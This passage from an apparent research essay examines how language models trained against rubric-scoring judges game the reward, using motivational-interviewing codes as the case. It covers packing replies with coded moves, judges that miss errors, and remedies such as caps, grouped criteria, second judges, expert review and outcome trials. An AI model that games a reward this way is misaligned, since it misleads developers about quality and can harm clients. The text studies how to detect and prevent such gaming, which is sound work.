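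Rewarding only criteria that the model hasn't yet met in the conversation would suit some counseling moves better than others. A client who says ten important things may need ten reflections, but a model credited only for the first would have no incentive to give the rest. The coder could instead credit each reflection of something new the client has expressed, but would then have to decide what counts as new. Under the original rule, a packed reply would also get the most reward at the start of a conversation, when every code is still available, and a myopic model gains nothing by saving codes for later.

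A cap on the points for each turn deals with packing more directly. If a turn can earn at most one point, the short reply and the packed reply both score 1 when the judge makes no errors. But suppose the judge recognizes each code only 70% of the time, independently of the others. The short reply then earns 0.7 on average, while the packed reply earns a point unless the judge misses all four codes:

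1 − 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.99

Without the cap, the packed reply would earn 2.8 points. The cap cuts its advantage from 2.1 points to about 0.3, but the model still gains by including extra codes in case some don't score. It would gain less if the judge first had to name the main move in the turn and then scored only that move.

Limiting length is a weaker remedy. In the medical study, shortening the trained model's answers by 42% did not change its score on the physicians' criteria. A developer who wants shorter turns is better off counting words with software than asking a judge model. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested a judge model on 100 chatbot conversations, and the judge recognized 70% of the replies that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long.

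Xie and colleagues capped the total credit for each type of criterion, scored each step separately and subtracted points for known errors. They also changed how training used the scores. Together, these changes reduced endless rechecking from 48.1% of attempts to 26.5%, so the caps may account for only part of the drop. Their reward also included whether the final answer was correct, and a counseling turn has no such check.

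#### Penalties that a model can't buy back

Subtracting points for a wrong move helps only if the model can't earn them back in the same turn. If the packed reply also included "You need to stop drinking on weeknights", it would earn three points for MI-adherent codes and lose one for persuasion, so it would still outscore the short reply 2 to 0.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes grouping the criteria so that a group earns credit only if the answer meets all of them. Each group also has a failure clause, which names something that cancels the credit whatever else the answer contains. Suppose a group has two criteria, that a reflection is accurate and that it suits the moment, and a model's reflections are accurate 50% of the time and suitable 20% of the time. If the two are independent and accuracy rises to 90%, the average reward rises by 0.20 when each criterion is worth half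 a point, but by only 0.08 when the model needs both to earn one point. If suitability then rises from 20% to 60%, the separate points add another 0.20 and the grouped point adds 0.36, so grouping gives a larger reward for improving the harder skill.

In the medical study, the grouped reward raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, and the checklist score also improved slightly. An answer lost 5.8 points for adding a needless high-risk test, whereas under the original reward it had gained 0.3. But the untrained model had scored 54.1 on the physicians' criteria, so most of the drop from training remained. An answer could still offset failing one group by satisfying another.

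Grouping also makes the reward more sensitive to coding errors. If a coder judges each of three criteria correctly 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, a turn that meets all three gets credit only 73% of the time.

#### Changing the criteria themselves

Other researchers try to give the model less to exploit by changing the checklist. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes how to find and repair defects in a checklist before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out randomly chosen criteria at each training step, so that the checklist varies during training. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria based on errors the model makes during training.

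Repairing the scheme before training seems the safest choice for practice codes, because developers can show the revised rules to practitioners before using them. Randomly omitting criteria makes it harder for a model to rely on any one of them, but a habit that earns credit under most versions of the checklist would still be rewarded. Revising codes during training can close a loophole soon after it appears, but it also moves the scheme away from the one researchers have studied, and scores from before and after a revision are no longer comparable.

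### Checking with judges outside the training

A developer can have a second judge score the trained model's turns without using those scores in training. If the training judge's scores rise a lot and the second judge's don't, the model has probably learned to exploit the first judge's weaknesses. Rao and Callison-Burch tried this after a small training run on following complex instructions. The training judge's average score rose by 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. A different judge's average score, on freshly written answers, rose by 0.023, which could have been due to chance. The researchers had also picked the best of ten saved versions of the model using the same questions on which they reported the first gain, so the 0.039 was probably too high.

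The second judge should come from a different model family. In the medical study, scores on the physicians' criteria also declined when the judge was a model from the training judge's family, but by less than they did with the main evaluator. Running one judge repeatedly is no substitute. When Rao and Callison-Burch took the majority vote of three or five runs of the same model, accuracy rose by at most 1.1 percentage points for the best judge they tested and fell for another. A panel of judges from three model families was less accurate than its best member alone because one of the three was very poor.

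Independent judges can also contradict each other. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that two judges compared a model's science answers from before and after training without seeing a checklist. One preferred the answer from before training in 1.2% of pairs and the other in 90.3%. A developer who used only one of these judges would have been confident in the result and could not have detected the disagreement from its score.

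A second judge that uses the same codes can't detect a fault in the codes. Even with the strong training judge, Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges given the checklist preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. So a developer should ask some judges which turn would help the client more, without showing them the MITI.

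Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They put the checklist in the model's prompt, had it write answers, and compared how likely the model was to write those answers with and without the checklist. As the model learned to meet the criteria unprompted, the two likelihoods moved closer together. With the weak judge, this progress stopped or reversed at about the time the panel's scores did, so a developer could have used it as a signal to stop training. But the measure is useful only if the checklist describes good answers. If the scheme rewarded packed replies, the measure would keep improving as a model learned to write them.

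### Expert review and real outcomes

Experts who read whole conversations can notice problems that the codes miss. Only 6.7% of GPTCoach's codes were inconsistent with MI, but one of the experienced coders likened its MITI scores to those of counselors in training. When users voiced change talk, GPTCoach tended to respond with encouragement or advice instead of drawing out more of it. The coders wanted it to use more reflections and give less information.

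For a fair test, the reviewers should read conversations from before and after training in random order, without the scores, and say which counselor they would prefer for a client. They may still recognize the trained model by its style. Reviewers who learned the MITI, as the coders did, may also miss the same problems as the coders, so it would help to include some experienced counselors who don't use it.

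Review is also unreliable when a problem is rare. If an exploit appears in 2% of turns, an expert who reads 20 random turns has a 67% chance of seeing none of it, and one who reads 100 still has a 13% chance. Reviewers could find more by also reading the highest-scoring turns and those on which two judges disagree. They would still need the random sample, because an exploit that fools both judges may receive only ordinary scores.

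The most direct check is whether clients or students do better. A developer could randomly assign them to the model from before or after training, then have someone who doesn't know the assignment measure the outcome. If the coded scores had risen but outcomes hadn't improved, the developer would have good reason to suspect gaming.

Such an audit needs many people. If weekly drinking has a standard deviation of 10 drinks and training reduces it by 2 drinks, a trial needs about 390 clients per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. For a reduction of 1 drink, it needs about 1,570 per group. A smaller audit that found no difference couldn't distinguish gaming from a modest real benefit. Tutoring is easier to audit because a test can follow soon after the lesson.

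An audit also doesn't identify the cause of a poor result, which might be replies packed with coded moves, bad timing or a judge's errors, so the developer still has to read the conversations. If the developer runs many audits and always keeps the version with the best outcomes, the audits become a form of training on outcomes. An audit should therefore also measure harms such as pressure on clients and dependence on the model.
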